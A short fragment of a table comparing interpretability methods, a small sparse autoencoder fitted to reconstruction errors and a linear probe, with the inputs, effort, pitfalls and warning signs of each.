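| Small SAE fitted to errors | A general SAE and probably at least 200 million tokens from the domain | Training a small SAE and running both | Some new latents may repair old errors instead of capturing new concepts | Worse reconstruction of general text, or new latents that duplicate old ones |
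| Linear probe | A known concept and examples with and without it | Collecting and checking the examples | The probe may follow something that merely accompanies the concept | Accuracy drops on new sources or on pairs that differ only in the concept |
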